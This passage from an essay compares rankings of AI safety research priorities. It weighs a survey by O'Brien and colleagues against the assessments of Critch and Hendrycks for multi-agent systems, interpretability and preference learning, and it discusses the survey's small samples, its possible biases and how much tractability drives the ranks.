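- Tractability: an additional $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

The "promise" score is the product of the two averages, with a maximum of 25. The ranking excludes 29 topics that had too few ratings. Research on predicting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25.

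Several multi-agent topics ranked high. Measuring and testing multi-agent systems came 7th, their security 8th, and the safety of their interactions 11th. Detecting and preventing collusion came 17th. Checking and applying interpretability methods came 13th, but explainability came 40th and the study of how a model's internal structure develops came 50th. Better ways to elicit people's preferences came 43rd. Managing conflicts between values, a subject close to social choice, came 10th. Decision theory, which is part of agent foundations, came 53rd.

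| Subject | Critch, helpfulness | Hendrycks, importance / neglect / tractability | O'Brien and colleagues, rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent systems and cooperation | 2 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 7th, 8th, 11th and 17th |
| Interpretability | 8 | 3 / 1 / 1 | 13th, 40th and 50th |
| Preference learning | 1 | Left out | 43rd |

Preference learning does poorly by all three methods, which gives Critch's low score some support. But survey participants rated the importance of eliciting preferences 3.6 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "agree". A ranking of 43rd reflects the strength of the alternatives and doesn't imply that the work is nearly worthless.

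The survey is weaker evidence for Critch's view that multipolar problems matter most. An accident that kills 101 people meets the survey's definition of severe harm, and the topics that best prevent such accidents may do little against extinction. The importance question also assumes that people use the solutions, whereas Critch lowered his scores when he expected people to misuse the results. One participant worried that research on predicting new abilities would also help people build them, but the question didn't cover such effects.

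The exact order means little because so few people rated each topic. Only seven rated the measurement and testing of multi-agent systems, and the topic would have fallen from 7th to 10th if one of them had rated its importance one point lower. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that participants may have favoured their own subjects, which couldn't be checked because the survey was anonymous. They also acknowledged that fairness and privacy may have been underrepresented because many participants were machine-learning academics.

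Tractability can also strongly affect a topic's rank under their method. Controlling who can reach a model's internal data had an average importance of 4.75, higher than nearly every other topic, but came 44th because participants doubted that $10 million would achieve much. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, instead gives separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. Its most important priorities tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, while its most cost-effective ones are basics such as shared resources and procedures for responding to incidents.

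Critch's table has no separate column for tractability. His helpfulness scores may include tractability, since they depend on what he expected research to produce, but a reader can't tell how much. Someone who shared his view of the risk could reasonably choose a different area if she thought progress there would be easier.
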